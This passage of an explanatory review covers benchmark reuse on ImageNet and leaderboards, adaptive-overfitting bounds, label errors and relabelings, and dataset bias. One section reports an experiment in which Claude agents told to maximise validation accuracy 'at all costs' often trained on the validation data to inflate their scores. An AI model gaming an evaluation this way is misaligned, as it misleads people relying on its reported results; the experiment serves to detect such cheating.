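| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (digits turned into signals) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41% |
| MRPC (spotting paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% |

The ranges cover the eight designs. In many runs cheating brought no gain, because the same settings came first on both sets of data. Cheating also left the order of the eight designs unchanged on three of the five benchmarks, and it swapped only one neighbouring pair on each of the other two.

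Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on test data as long as they say so, but their own results on MRPC call for more caution. Without tuning on test data, DeBERTa ranked first with 86.2 percent and RoBERTa came second. RoBERTa scored 87.1 percent when tuned on the test set, so it would have taken first place if its developers alone had done this. Rankings hold up when everyone tunes on test data to the same degree, which readers of a leaderboard can't check. Comparing this bias with run-to-run noise also understates the problem a little, since averaging several runs reduces the noise but not the bias.

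The experiment also measures only what one team gains from one search of thirty random tries, while ImageNet went through thousands of searches by teams who read each other's papers. It still shows that ordinary tuning overfits much less efficiently than the majority-vote attack.

### Why researchers stayed far from the worst case

Blum and Hardt suggested an explanation in 2015. If researchers use the scores only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they are following the Ladder without knowing it.

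This description of behaviour is only partly right. Fregonara and colleagues list widely used code that responds to much smaller differences, down to fractions of a point. The official training example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, scores the model on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. The published code for the language model RoBERTa keeps only the version with the highest validation accuracy and reports its score on the same data.

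Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether the extra detail helps, using AI agents in place of human researchers. Each agent, an instance of Anthropic's Claude Opus, edited training code, trained a model, asked for feedback from a validation set and tried again. The eight tasks included ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Depending on the condition, the agent saw either the model's numerical score or only whether the model had beaten the best so far, which is one bit of information per attempt.

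Agents with one-bit feedback did as well as those with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. The approaches apparently differed enough in performance that a yes or no was all the feedback the agents needed.

One-bit feedback also makes it easy to count possible histories, as with the Ladder. The researchers allowed at most 50 attempts and seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so only one history leads to the first improvement. About 14 million histories can lead to the seventh, which is the number of ways to place the six later improvements among the remaining 49 attempts. For 5,000 validation images, the union bound limits the error to 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, with 95 percent confidence that all seven limits hold at once. A sharper calculation reduced the limits to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification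 tasks. The actual differences between validation accuracy and accuracy on untouched data were between 0 and 1.9 points.

This version has no minimum step, so the agent learns of every improvement, however small. It protects against overfitting because few histories are possible, so researchers might be fairly safe even if they chase minor gains, provided they use little other information from the scores.

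### Models that make the same mistakes

The union bound adds up each model's chance of a misleading test score as if the models were unrelated. But two models that are right and wrong on the same images tend to get misleading scores together, so testing the second adds little risk. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how similar ImageNet models are, using 66 from the ImageNetV2 study.

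The 66 models had an average accuracy of 75.6 percent. If their mistakes were independent, two models would be both right or both wrong on 62 percent of images, averaged across all pairs. The measured figure was 85 percent. All 66 models were right on 27.8 percent of the images, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7 percent.

Under a careful version of the ordinary union bound, one can test about 257,000 fixed models before the risk that some score is off by more than a percentage point reaches 5 percent. Accounting for the measured similarity between models raises this number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million if we also assume that each image is either easy for every model or hard in a way that makes their mistakes independent. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't quite fit this assumption, but they expect the true number to be even higher, because models also make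 similar mistakes on hard images.

Similarity between models doesn't prevent progress, since two models that agree on 85 percent of images can still differ in accuracy by up to 15 points. Automated searches also produce similar models. When the team ran one to find good network designs on CIFAR-10, 20 randomly chosen designs agreed with each other on 97.5 percent of images.

However, these figures are for models fixed in advance, while the puzzle is about models chosen in response to earlier scores. An analyst who sees exact scores on 50,000 images could get any of 50,001 results for the first model and choose a different second model for each. There are then up to 2.5 billion possible third models, more than the 100 million that the most generous calculation covers. Mania and colleagues prove a better bound for adaptive choices, but it requires all the models an analyst might have tried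 to be similar, including those nobody built. Real models are similar, which must help, but by these calculations similarity explains only a small part of the gap between theory and practice.

Zrnic and Hardt suggest that people also use little from papers more than a year or two old, which limits how much information about the test set can build up. Feldman and colleagues found that having many categories reduces overfitting. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 labels is almost always wrong, so an attacker learns less from the score of a random answer sheet than they would with two labels. Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these effects.

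### Recipes that fit in a few lines

The most promising explanation is again a counting argument. If every model that researchers could plausibly have produced can be described in at most b bits, there are only about 2^b such models, and the union bound covers all of them, however the researchers chose among them. But modern networks have tens of millions of learned numbers, which would make b enormous and the bound useless.

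Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, avoid this by describing the training recipe and leaving out the trained weights. Anyone who follows a published recipe starts from different random values and ends up with different weights but about the same accuracy. The recipe therefore contains everything the original researchers could have learned from the test set.

The recipe's length depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knew everything about the field when the test set came out, then slept like Rip van Winkle until now. This referee would understand "Train with momentum 0.9", because momentum was a familiar technique before 2012, but not "Use batch normalization". Researchers invented batch normalization later, and it may have caught on because it raised scores on benchmarks such as ImageNet. The recipe therefore has to include its formula,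 which takes about 100 bits.

For a recipe of b bits the bound is

true error ≤ test error + √(2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × (b + log₂(C/δ)) / n),

where p is the upper limit itself (one solves for the value that makes the two sides equal), C is the longest recipe allowed, here 5,000 bits, and δ is 0.05. Arora and Zhang describe ResNet-152, a leading network of 2015, in 426 bits. Its top-5 error on the validation images is 4.49 percent, and the formula limits the true error to 7.39 percent. A recipe for DenseNet-264 takes 362 bits and raises the limit on its error from the measured 5.29 percent to 8.08.

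These figures generously assume that English text takes one bit per character and that the referee already knows how AlexNet was built. The second assumption rests on AlexNet's designers having worked with the 2010 contest data. If the referee doesn't know AlexNet and each word takes ten bits, describing ResNet-152 takes 1,032 bits and the limit on its true error rises to 9.49 percent. Reuse and chance together could then have made its error look up to five points lower than it was. This result is still far better than that of the adaptive theory, which gives no useful limit once submissions outnumber images, but it does not prove that the true inflation was close to zero.

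Bertran and colleagues tested the idea with AI agents, which, unlike human researchers, can be restarted with no memory of what they have seen. After one agent had made up to several hundred attempts to improve a model, a second agent read the log and summarised the winning strategy in 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A third agent received this summary and the training data, with no access to the validation set, the code or the log, and tried to match the first agent's result.

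It succeeded in 38 of 41 cases, with success defined as a result at most 5 percent worse in relative terms. All three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the short summary left out details that mattered. With no summary, the third agent did only as well as the first agent's first attempt. A 16-token summary was enough for a language model with about 30 unusual design choices, but an eight-token summary left out items such as the batch size, and performance fell sharply.

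If real progress can be described in a few words, gains from overfitting shouldn't be, because they depend on details of particular test examples. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave agents full access to the validation examples and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". In several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels to reward memorising. The agents often trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on untouched data. Agents working from a 128-token summary could not reproduce any of these 38 results, but they reproduced all but 6 of the other 64.

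That is a good way to detect blatant cheating, but the experiment did not try to imitate slow overfitting by honest researchers. Treating the third agent as Rip van Winkle is also a problem, because Claude was trained on text that includes years of papers about ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so it already has information about which techniques do well on them. A few tokens can draw out that information, including any part that is specific to those test images. The experiment shows that little information leaks from the validation set during one agent's search, but it can't rule out that the whole field had already picked up such information before the search began.

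### Benchmarks with many criteria

All of this evidence concerns benchmarks with a single main score. Language model benchmarks now often report results on many tasks, which users weigh differently. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can remove the protection the Ladder provides.

Suppose three models are submitted in order and tested on two criteria. The first has error rates of 10 and 90 percent, the second 40 and 40, and the third 90 and 10. On a leaderboard that averages the two criteria, their average error rates are 50, 40 and 50 percent, so the third model doesn't change the leaderboard and its developer learns nothing. But for a user who cares only about the second criterion, the third model cuts the error rate from 40 percent to 10. An organiser who wants to serve this user has to report that improvement, which reveals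 more information about the test set.

The Ladder works because a single score can improve by a fixed margin only a limited number of times. If there are d criteria and users can weight them freely, the number of models that can each become the best for some user by that margin grows exponentially with d. In the worst case, nearly every submission sets a record under some weighting, so the organiser must again give feedback on nearly all of them.

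The main theorem gives the size of the test set that an organiser needs in order to track the best score under every weighting, to a fixed accuracy, over k adaptive submissions:

- If the number of criteria stays fixed as k grows, the test set needs to grow like log k, as with a single score.
- If the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k, the test set needs to grow like √k.

The theorem's phase transition lies between these two regimes, where the required test set size grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches √k. When submissions increase from a thousand to a million, log k doubles, while √k becomes about 32 times as large. The logarithm of a million is only about 14 (20 in base 2), so the number of criteria at which reuse becomes dangerous could be fairly small, although the theorem does not give the constant. The √k requirement holds for any reporting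 rule, including ones that add noise to the scores or reveal only which model is approximately best.

This does so much harm because users can mix criteria freely. If they could ask for the best model on only one criterion at a time, the number of possible records would grow in proportion to d, and the √k regime would begin only when there were about as many criteria as submissions.

To see whether this matters for real data, Allouah and Duchi attacked stored results from four language model benchmarks. They took two existing models that tend to fail on different questions and built "routers" that randomly chose which model answered each question. They made 2,048 routers for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the other three benchmarks. A final router then followed the majority vote of the most successful ones, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack.

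They compared two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the attacker sees a router's average score only if it sets a new record. With multi-criteria feedback, the attacker sees a router's results on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. A "false winner" is a final router that beats all the genuine models on the reused questions but not on a held-out set. The score gap is the largest difference during the attack between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. The table gives the gap's 90th percentile over 250 trials.

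| Benchmark | Score gap, many criteria (points) | Score gap, single score (points) | False winners, many criteria | False winners, single score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |

No router came first on the held-out questions in any trial, so every victory was false. The benchmarks had only five to ten criteria, so the problem can arise with an ordinary number of them. The rates were high even for single scores because this version published every new record, however small, while the Ladder requires a clear improvement. When the organiser reported only improvements of more than half a point, the rate of false winners on HELM Capabilities fell to 8.4 percent with a single score, but only to 66.8 percent with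 many criteria. Larger margins reduced it further but also hid some genuine progress.

These are deliberate attacks, and the paper doesn't establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Developers don't normally combine thousands of random routers, and the similarity of models or the brevity of good recipes may also protect benchmarks with many criteria. But we can't infer that protection from ImageNet's reassuring history, either for these benchmarks or for safety suites that report many criteria at once. Allouah and Duchi think an answer would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the resulting gains persist on fresh examples.

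## Wrong labels, and models that learned to reproduce them

So far, an answer has counted as correct if it matched the label that came with the image. Many of those labels are wrong or incomplete. From 2020 on, several teams relabelled the 50,000 validation images to record what was in them. Their new labels help separate models' progress at recognising objects from their progress at predicting which label the original process would have given an image.

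### How the errors arose

The original workers judged one proposed name at a time, so they could approve a name that looked acceptable on its own but was clearly wrong next to the alternatives. Beyer and colleagues show a school bus labeled "passenger car" and a feather boa labeled "quill". "School bus" and "feather boa" are both ImageNet categories, but the workers who approved the wrong labels never saw those options.

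Other errors come from the categories themselves. The organisers tried to choose 1,000 categories that didn't contain one another, but *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that some do. An African elephant can also be a "tusker", and a "bathtub" is also a "tub". Some categories are duplicates in practice. Hardly anyone now distinguishes a "laptop" from a "notebook" computer. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the search engines returned sunglasses and the workers approved them, so ImageNet has two categories of sunglasses. The paper lists 151 categories that overlap, mean nearly the same thing or usually appear together. OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, scored 73 percent on these and 87 percent on the others.

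Animals are a particular problem because crowd workers can't tell many species apart. The "tiger cat" category should contain striped domestic cats, but it also includes small South American wild cats and many tigers. An expert who relabeled four categories from the weasel family found that 68 percent of the "mink" labels were correct, 44 percent of "weasel", 32 percent of "polecat" and 2 percent of "black-footed ferret" (one of 50 validation images). Most of the other 49 images in that category show domestic ferrets, which have no category of their own. Anzaku et al. report that ecologists who checked 269 categories, mainly of wild animals, found 12 percent of the labels wrong overall and more than 90 percent wrong in some categories.

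The training images for the weasel family have many wrong labels too, so a model can learn to call a domestic ferret a black-footed ferret and then be marked correct for it on the validation set. A model that learned what the category names mean from other data, such as OpenCLIP, is at a disadvantage. All the "canoe" images in the validation set show kayaks, and OpenCLIP was marked correct on 48 percent of them. When Kisel and colleagues changed the category's name to "kayak", its score rose to 100 percent.

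Many pictures show several objects, but the label names only one. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also contains objects from at least 11 other categories, including a keyboard, a printer and an iPod. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found exact copies of 797 validation images in the training set, each with a different label from the validation image. Apparently the organisers had removed duplicates within each category but not across categories. In a sample that the team could check, two thirds of the training labels on these copies also correctly described the picture.

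### Why the counts differ

Estimates of the share of wrong labels range from about 6 to 20 percent. Most of the variation comes from which images people checked and what they counted as an error.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a model to choose which images to check. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave every validation image a probability for each category. A statistical method called confident learning used these probabilities to estimate how often images of one category were labeled as another, and from that the total number of errors. It then flagged that many images, starting with those where the model's probability for another category most exceeded its probability for the given label.

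This flagged 5,440 images. Five crowd workers said whether they saw the labeled object in each image, the object the model suggested, both or neither. The team counted a label as wrong unless at least three of the five chose it alone. They found 2,916 errors, or 5.8 percent of the validation set. The average error rate across ten popular test sets of images, text and sound was at least 3.3 percent.

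The 5.8 percent is a minimum because nobody had checked the 44,560 images that the method did not flag. To estimate what it had missed, experts reviewed one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 categories, along with a similar number of flagged ones. They averaged 67 seconds per image, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers, and judged 16 percent of the unflagged images to have label errors. Unflagged images make up 89 percent of the set, so this adds about 14 percentage points, for a total of roughly 20 percent.

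However, these counts include pictures that do show the labeled object along with another one. These account for 9.1 of the 16 percent. If we leave them out of both the flagged and unflagged groups, the total is about 11 percent.

Beyer and colleagues let people compare several names at once. Their relabeling, ReaL (short for "reassessed labels"), began with the guesses of 19 models. Using 256 images labeled by five experts, the team found a group of six models whose guesses still covered 97 percent of the correct labels. The team kept an image's original label if all the models agreed with it. Five raters saw each of the remaining 24,889 images with up to eight candidate names at a time and answered yes, no or maybe for each name. A statistical model then combined the answers, allowing for how error-prone each rater was. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth rater's vote, because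 the raters weren't experts on species. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 images because no candidate was accepted for them.

The most thorough relabeling is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published in August 2026 in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators and gave each one groups of related categories. Before labeling, the annotators looked at each category's images and wrote a definition that matched them. For example, WordNet defines "ear" as a spike of grain, but most images in that category show corn.

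The annotators then drew a box around each object that belonged to any of the 1,000 categories. At first they marked everything they could find, including objects only a few dozen pixels wide, but the results depended too much on how hard each person looked. The team then limited the boxes to objects that a viewer notices immediately. Models suggested labels throughout, and the annotators could accept or ignore them.

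By this count about 12 percent of the original labels are wrong:

- 2,763 images show objects from one category, but a different one from the label.
- 1,387 images show objects from several categories, none of them the labeled one.
- 1,886 images, or 3.8 percent of the set, show nothing from any ImageNet category.

Of all images, 33.3 percent have several valid labels, and the original label is usually one of them. The 12 percent figure would have been higher if the annotators had followed WordNet strictly, because they preferred to rename a category when nearly all its images showed something else.

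| Relabeling | Images people checked | Names they could choose from | Wrong labels | Several valid labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northcutt and colleagues (2021) | 5,440, plus an expert sample | The given label and one alternative | 5.8%, or about 20% with the expert estimate | Counted as errors |
| ReaL (2020) | 24,889 | Candidates from six models, plus the original label | 15.7% | 14.9% |
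| ReImageNet (2026) | 50,000 | All 1,000 categories | 12% | 33.3% |

The 15.7 percent for ReaL comes from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), which counts the dropped images as mislabeled. Guo also compared ReaL with ReImageNet, leaving out the 2 percent of images on which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure. The two agree for 86 percent of images on whether the original label is right, but most labels are right, so even careless relabelings would agree often. 3,008 images are mislabeled according to both, 2,402 only according to ReImageNet, and 4,448 only according to ReaL. The two therefore agree on less than a third of the images that are mislabeled according to at least one of them.

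We can therefore be fairly confident that between a ninth and a sixth of the labels are wrong, but much less confident about which ones. That uncertainty matters for any result that depends on individual images.

### Gains that shrank on the new labels

On ReaL, a model's first guess counts as correct if it matches any label that raters accepted for the image. Beyer and colleagues compared about 30 models' scores on ReaL with their scores on the original labels. Each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the less accurate half, which were mostly earlier models, but only 0.51 points among the more accurate half.

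We would expect a slope below 1 even if all the progress were real, because models make fewer errors under the more generous rule and so have less room to improve. The slopes therefore don't show that half of the recent progress was illusory. Comparing proportional reductions in error avoids this problem. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, errors fell by 45 percent on the old labels and by 54 percent on ReaL. Between ResNet-50 and Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, they fell by 51 percent on the old labels and 45 percent on ReaL. Early progress looks better on the new labels than on the old ones, and later progress looks worse, but the change is milder than the two slopes suggest.

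The best models had also overtaken the original labels. Those labels score 90.0 percent on ReaL when treated as a model's answers, while Noisy Student and another model, BiT-L, both scored 90.5. BiT-L had an advantage because it was one of the six models that proposed the candidate names, so its answer was always among the options. Noisy Student was not one of the six. Still, a half-point lead is small given how much the relabelings disagree.

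### The "desktop computer" case

Beyer and colleagues suspected that labelling bias leads a model to gain more on the old labels than on better ones. Labelling bias means regularities in the labels that come from how people gathered them rather than from what the images show. Their test uses an imaginary guesser that picks at random from an image's valid labels. If an image has k valid labels, the guesser matches the official one with probability 1/k, so its accuracy on a category is the average of 1/k over the category's images.

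In the "desktop computer" category, most pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are also ImageNet categories. A picture with all four has k = 4, so the guesser has a 25 percent chance. Over the whole category, the guesser's accuracy is 29.9 percent, while Noisy Student's is 71.1 percent.

To do this, a model has to detect a difference between pictures labeled "desktop computer" and pictures labeled "monitor", even when both contain the same objects. Presumably searches for the two terms return pictures that differ in framing or style. The training images came from the same kind of search, so a model had plenty of examples to learn from. Leaving out fine-grained animal categories, Beyer and colleagues found 253 categories in which the guesser scores below 90 percent. The best models generally did better than the guesser in these categories, while older ones often did not.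 On "muzzle", for instance, the guesser scores 74 percent, VGG-16 (a network from 2014) 55 and Noisy Student 100.

This is good evidence that the labels contain a pattern and that the models learned it, but the pattern may not be an artefact of the search. People who search for a desktop computer may get pictures in which the computer is the most prominent object, and it is sensible for a model to name that object. In ReImageNet's pictures with several valid labels, the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested named the largest object's category about 50 to 59 percent of the time. Prominence probably explains part of the difference between 30 and 71 percent. It can't explain all of it, since VGG-16 already scored 60 percent on "desktop computer" and later models still gained another 11 points.

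Images whose label is wrong make a cleaner test, because skill at recognising objects shouldn't help a model find the official answer. The figures from Volkov and colleagues allow a rough calculation for EVA-02, the best of their ten models. On the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet category, it matched the old label about 43,900 times. At most 42,600 of those matches can be on images whose old label is valid. The other 1,300 or more must be on the 4,150 images whose label is wrong, so EVA-02 reproduced the wrong label for roughly a third of them. With 1,000 categories to choose from, luck can't explain that many matches. Some of these errors are easy to make, such as confusing look-alike species, but a model that had learned the right names would not repeat them so often.

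ImageNet-Hard is a collection of images that a well-known model had failed on. It includes 697 ImageNet pictures, some of them altered copies, in which ReImageNet's annotators found no object from any category. The most accurate model in Guo's study still gave the official label for 51 percent of them.

### Why new photographs could not reveal this

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by deliberately copying ImageNet's original procedure, including the searches by category name. A model that could tell a "desktop computer" search result from a "monitor" search result would therefore have the same advantage on both datasets and keep its lead on the new photographs. This makes the better models' continued lead on ImageNetV2 weaker evidence than it had seemed that progress on ImageNet was real.

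The two findings are therefore compatible. Researchers had not tuned their models much to 50,000 particular photographs, but the models had partly adapted to the way people produced the labels. Checking for this adaptation requires new labels, whether or not the images are new.

Anzaku et al. provide that check on ImageNetV2. Their annotators chose from 20 candidate names per image, and more experienced ones reviewed the difficult cases. Across 57 strong models, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with 0.58 extra points on the new labels, close to the 0.51 that Beyer and colleagues found on the original images. This suggests that the pattern comes from the procedure rather than from one set of photographs. The relationship was looser on ImageNetV2, though, where ordinary accuracy explained about three quarters of the variation in the new scores.

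### Which rankings held up

Wrong labels matter to someone choosing between two models only if they change which one ranks higher. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models before and after correcting the label errors they had found, and the order hardly changed.

They got a very different result on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first of the 34 models on the original labels of these images and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models can learn systematic patterns in wrong labels that small models lack the capacity to learn.

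The comparison itself produces part of this reversal. On a mislabeled image, a model can match the original label or the corrected one but not both, so a model that matches more of the original labels has fewer chances to match the corrected ones. The corrected labels were also predictions from a ResNet-50 that workers had confirmed, which probably helped closely related models, and ResNet-50 itself came second. The reversal fits the other evidence that better models reproduce more of the label errors, but it is weak evidence that small models recognize images more accurately.

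The team then asked how common such errors would have to be to change the overall ranking. They raised the share of corrected images from 2.9 percent by removing correctly labeled images at random. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when the share reached 9 percent. The experts' review suggests that the true share of errors in ImageNet, including those the method missed, is between 6 and 7 percent, which is still below that point. A company with a messier dataset of its own could more easily choose the wrong model.

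All of these models had learned from ImageNet's own labels. ReImageNet makes it possible to compare them with models that had not. The table gives top-1 accuracy on the images that show at least one category, and the new scoring accepts any valid label.

| Model | Main source of training | Old labels | New labels | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-02 | Finished on ImageNet labels | 91.33 | 91.38 | +0.05 |
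| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet labels | 87.07 | 88.23 | +1.16 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | Captioned pictures | 86.74 | 88.99 | +2.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | General text and images | 72.54 | 77.64 | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | General text and images | 70.95 | 77.04 | +6.09 |

The new rule gives every model more ways to be right, but EVA-02's score barely rises. It gains credit on pictures with several objects, where the old labels rejected valid answers, but loses almost as much on images where it had matched a wrong label. General-purpose models that take both text and images, such as GPT-5.4, had less opportunity to learn ImageNet's labeling patterns, and they gain five or six points.

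Correcting the labels narrows the gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 from 19 points to 14. Where the gaps were smaller, the order changes. SigLIP 2 was slightly behind EfficientNetV2 on the old labels and is slightly ahead on the new ones. Rankings based on the old labels seem more reliable among models trained in the same way than across different kinds of models, because models trained in the same way have had a similar chance to learn the labelling bias.

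But the new labels may also be biased. ReImageNet's annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, which is similar to SigLIP, and from general-purpose models in a second round of checks. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have nudged them towards certain labels. That could explain a small change like the one between SigLIP 2 and EfficientNetV2, but probably not a gain of five points.

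### What the best models still got wrong

Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five researchers review all 676 apparent mistakes that one strong model, ViT-3B, made on 20,000 validation images. An answer counted as a mistake if it didn't match the labels made by Shankar and colleagues, which already allowed several answers per image.

In 298 cases, or 44 percent, the panel decided that the model's answer was right, the case was unclear, or the label was faulty. Some of these decisions took research. In one picture, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of taxis there with the same body and style of licence plate.

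The panel classed 41 percent of the 378 genuine mistakes as major, meaning that someone who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. For example, the model labeled some pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. In more than three quarters of the mistakes, the model confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. In about 14 percent, it had apparently relied on the surroundings. It labeled one picture "dishwasher" when there was no dishwasher in it. It had probably learned this mistake from the training labels, since eight of the ten most similar training images showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view.

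The pattern also held for a second model and on ImageNetV2, where 47 of 100 apparent mistakes turned out to be correct answers or faulty labels. With the updated labels, ViT-3B scored 97.8 percent and the second model 98.6, both above the 97.4 scored by the best person Shankar and colleagues had tested. On objects alone, that person was still slightly ahead of both models.

These scores are probably too high, because the panel reviewed only the images on which a model disagreed with the accepted labels. If a model classifies a domestic ferret as a black-footed ferret and the accepted label has the same error, the panel never reviews the image. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Northcutt's method has a similar gap. It flags labels to which a model assigns a low probability, so it tends to miss errors that the model has learned.

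Corrections that can only add credit make a model look much better than corrections that can also remove it, as Guo's results on ImageNet-Hard show. When Guo added ReImageNet's labels to the accepted answers and kept the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose by 8 points, from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. Guo then accepted only ReImageNet's labels, on the images that show at least one category. Accuracy rose by just one point, from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, because the model lost credit for 13 percent of the answers that had previously counted as correct.

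### Hard benchmarks that collect wrong labels

When models get close to a perfect score on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the examples the models still get wrong. This selects for wrong labels as well as difficult images, because either can make a model fail. Guo's study, published in November 2026, measured the effect on ImageNet's validation images, where the two human relabelings make it possible to tell mislabeled images from difficult ones.

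All 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers in the main analysis got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of those images with a clear annotation in ReImageNet, 61 percent were mislabeled, compared with 11.1 percent of the whole validation set. The figure was 69 percent under the ReaL labels.

To see how the share gets so high, let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of images that pass the filter (here, those that every model fails), and c the share of mislabeled images that pass. The share of wrong labels among the images that pass is then

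θ = π × c / f.

Of the clearly annotated images, 11.1 percent were mislabeled (π) and about 3.75 percent passed the filter (f). About 21 percent of the mislabeled images passed, compared with only 1.6 percent of the correctly labeled ones. The share of wrong labels among the images that passed is therefore θ = 11.1 × 21 / 3.75, or about 62 percent, which matches the measured 61 percent apart from rounding. A model that recognises objects well will usually get a correctly labeled image right, so adding more models to the filter removes correctly labeled images much faster than mislabeled ones. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of images left, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

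Many of the correctly labeled images that all 66 models failed were not especially hard either. They often showed several objects, and at least one model had named an object that the label left out. The builder of a hard benchmark would want correctly labeled pictures of one kind of object that no model named, but only 11 percent of the images that all 66 models failed were like this.

The same thing has happened in at least one published benchmark. ImageNet-Hard was built from images that a CLIP model (an image-text model like OpenCLIP) got wrong in all of 324 differently zoomed and cropped versions. About half of the images come from ImageNet. According to ReImageNet, 32 percent of those that Guo could match and check show nothing that the benchmark accepts as an answer. In a sample from the benchmark's other sources, such as sketches, one human annotator judged 41 percent of the labels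 wrong, excluding images the annotator found unclear.

But filtering by failure doesn't have to end this way. ImageNet-A is also a collection of pictures that a model got wrong, but its builders had people pick out clear images of single objects. Guo's annotator found wrong labels on 10 percent of a small sample, about the same as in ImageNet itself, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 16 percent. Two AI models that Guo used as judges found only one of the 14 errors the annotator had found, so builders can't simply rely on such models to clean up a benchmark.

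Volkov and colleagues estimated the errors in six test sets derived from ImageNet without relabeling them. They looked only at images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, that shared answer was wrong 4.7 percent of the time by ReImageNet's labels. On ImageNetV2, it conflicted with the official label 11.2 percent of the time. The team attributes the difference to wrong labels and estimates that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images are mislabeled. Across the six sets, the rate of conflict was 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as the comparable error rate on ImageNet. The method assumes that the models' shared answers are as reliable on the derived sets as on ImageNet, which is doubtful for sets designed to be difficult. The estimate for ImageNetV2 is probably low, since Anzaku's relabeling implies that about 12 percent of its labels are wrong.

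Correcting a hard benchmark changes the scores more than the order of the models. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, models in the top ten moved by at most two places under the stricter scoring. Some images are also still difficult after careful checking. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had failed on and kept the 444 on which both relabelings found only the labeled category. A separate group of 36 models averaged 44 percent accuracy on these images and 79 percent on the whole validation set.

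### The 2012 labels are still the standard

ReaL has been available since 2020, but Volkov and colleagues report that most researchers still use the original 2012 labels, which keep new scores comparable with old ones. Using the original labels becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because wrong labels account for a growing share of the models' apparent mistakes. Guo puts that share at 18 percent for AlexNet and 42 percent for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers.

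ReImageNet also gives a rough idea of how much real improvement the old labels can still measure. Of the images that show at least one ImageNet category, 8.6 percent have a wrong label. A model that named only objects that were there, and always guessed correctly which of several objects the label referred to, would therefore score 91.4 percent on these images. EVA-02 already scores 91.3 percent. If ReImageNet is right, a model can score above 91.4 percent only by repeating some of the errors in the labels.

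## What ImageNet's pictures left out, and whether progress carried over to other tasks

Almost all of ImageNet's pictures are photographs that somebody chose to take and put online, and that several workers then recognised at a glance. If such photographs differ systematically from the world they are supposed to represent, the dataset is biased even if every label is correct. A model can then score well by relying on patterns that hold only in the dataset.

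### Guessing where a picture came from

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) looked for bias by comparing datasets with one another, because any neutral sample of the visual world to measure them against would be another dataset with its own biases. If the datasets were all fair samples of the same world, a classifier could only guess which one an image came from. A simple classifier trained on 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets, including ImageNet, identified the source of new images correctly 39 percent of the time, against 8 percent for guessing, and was still improving as training images were added.

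Some of this is harmless, because some datasets were meant to show whole scenes and others single objects. So they repeated the test using only cars cropped from the pictures in five datasets. The classifier identified the right dataset 61 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. Caltech-101 tended toward side views and ImageNet toward racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

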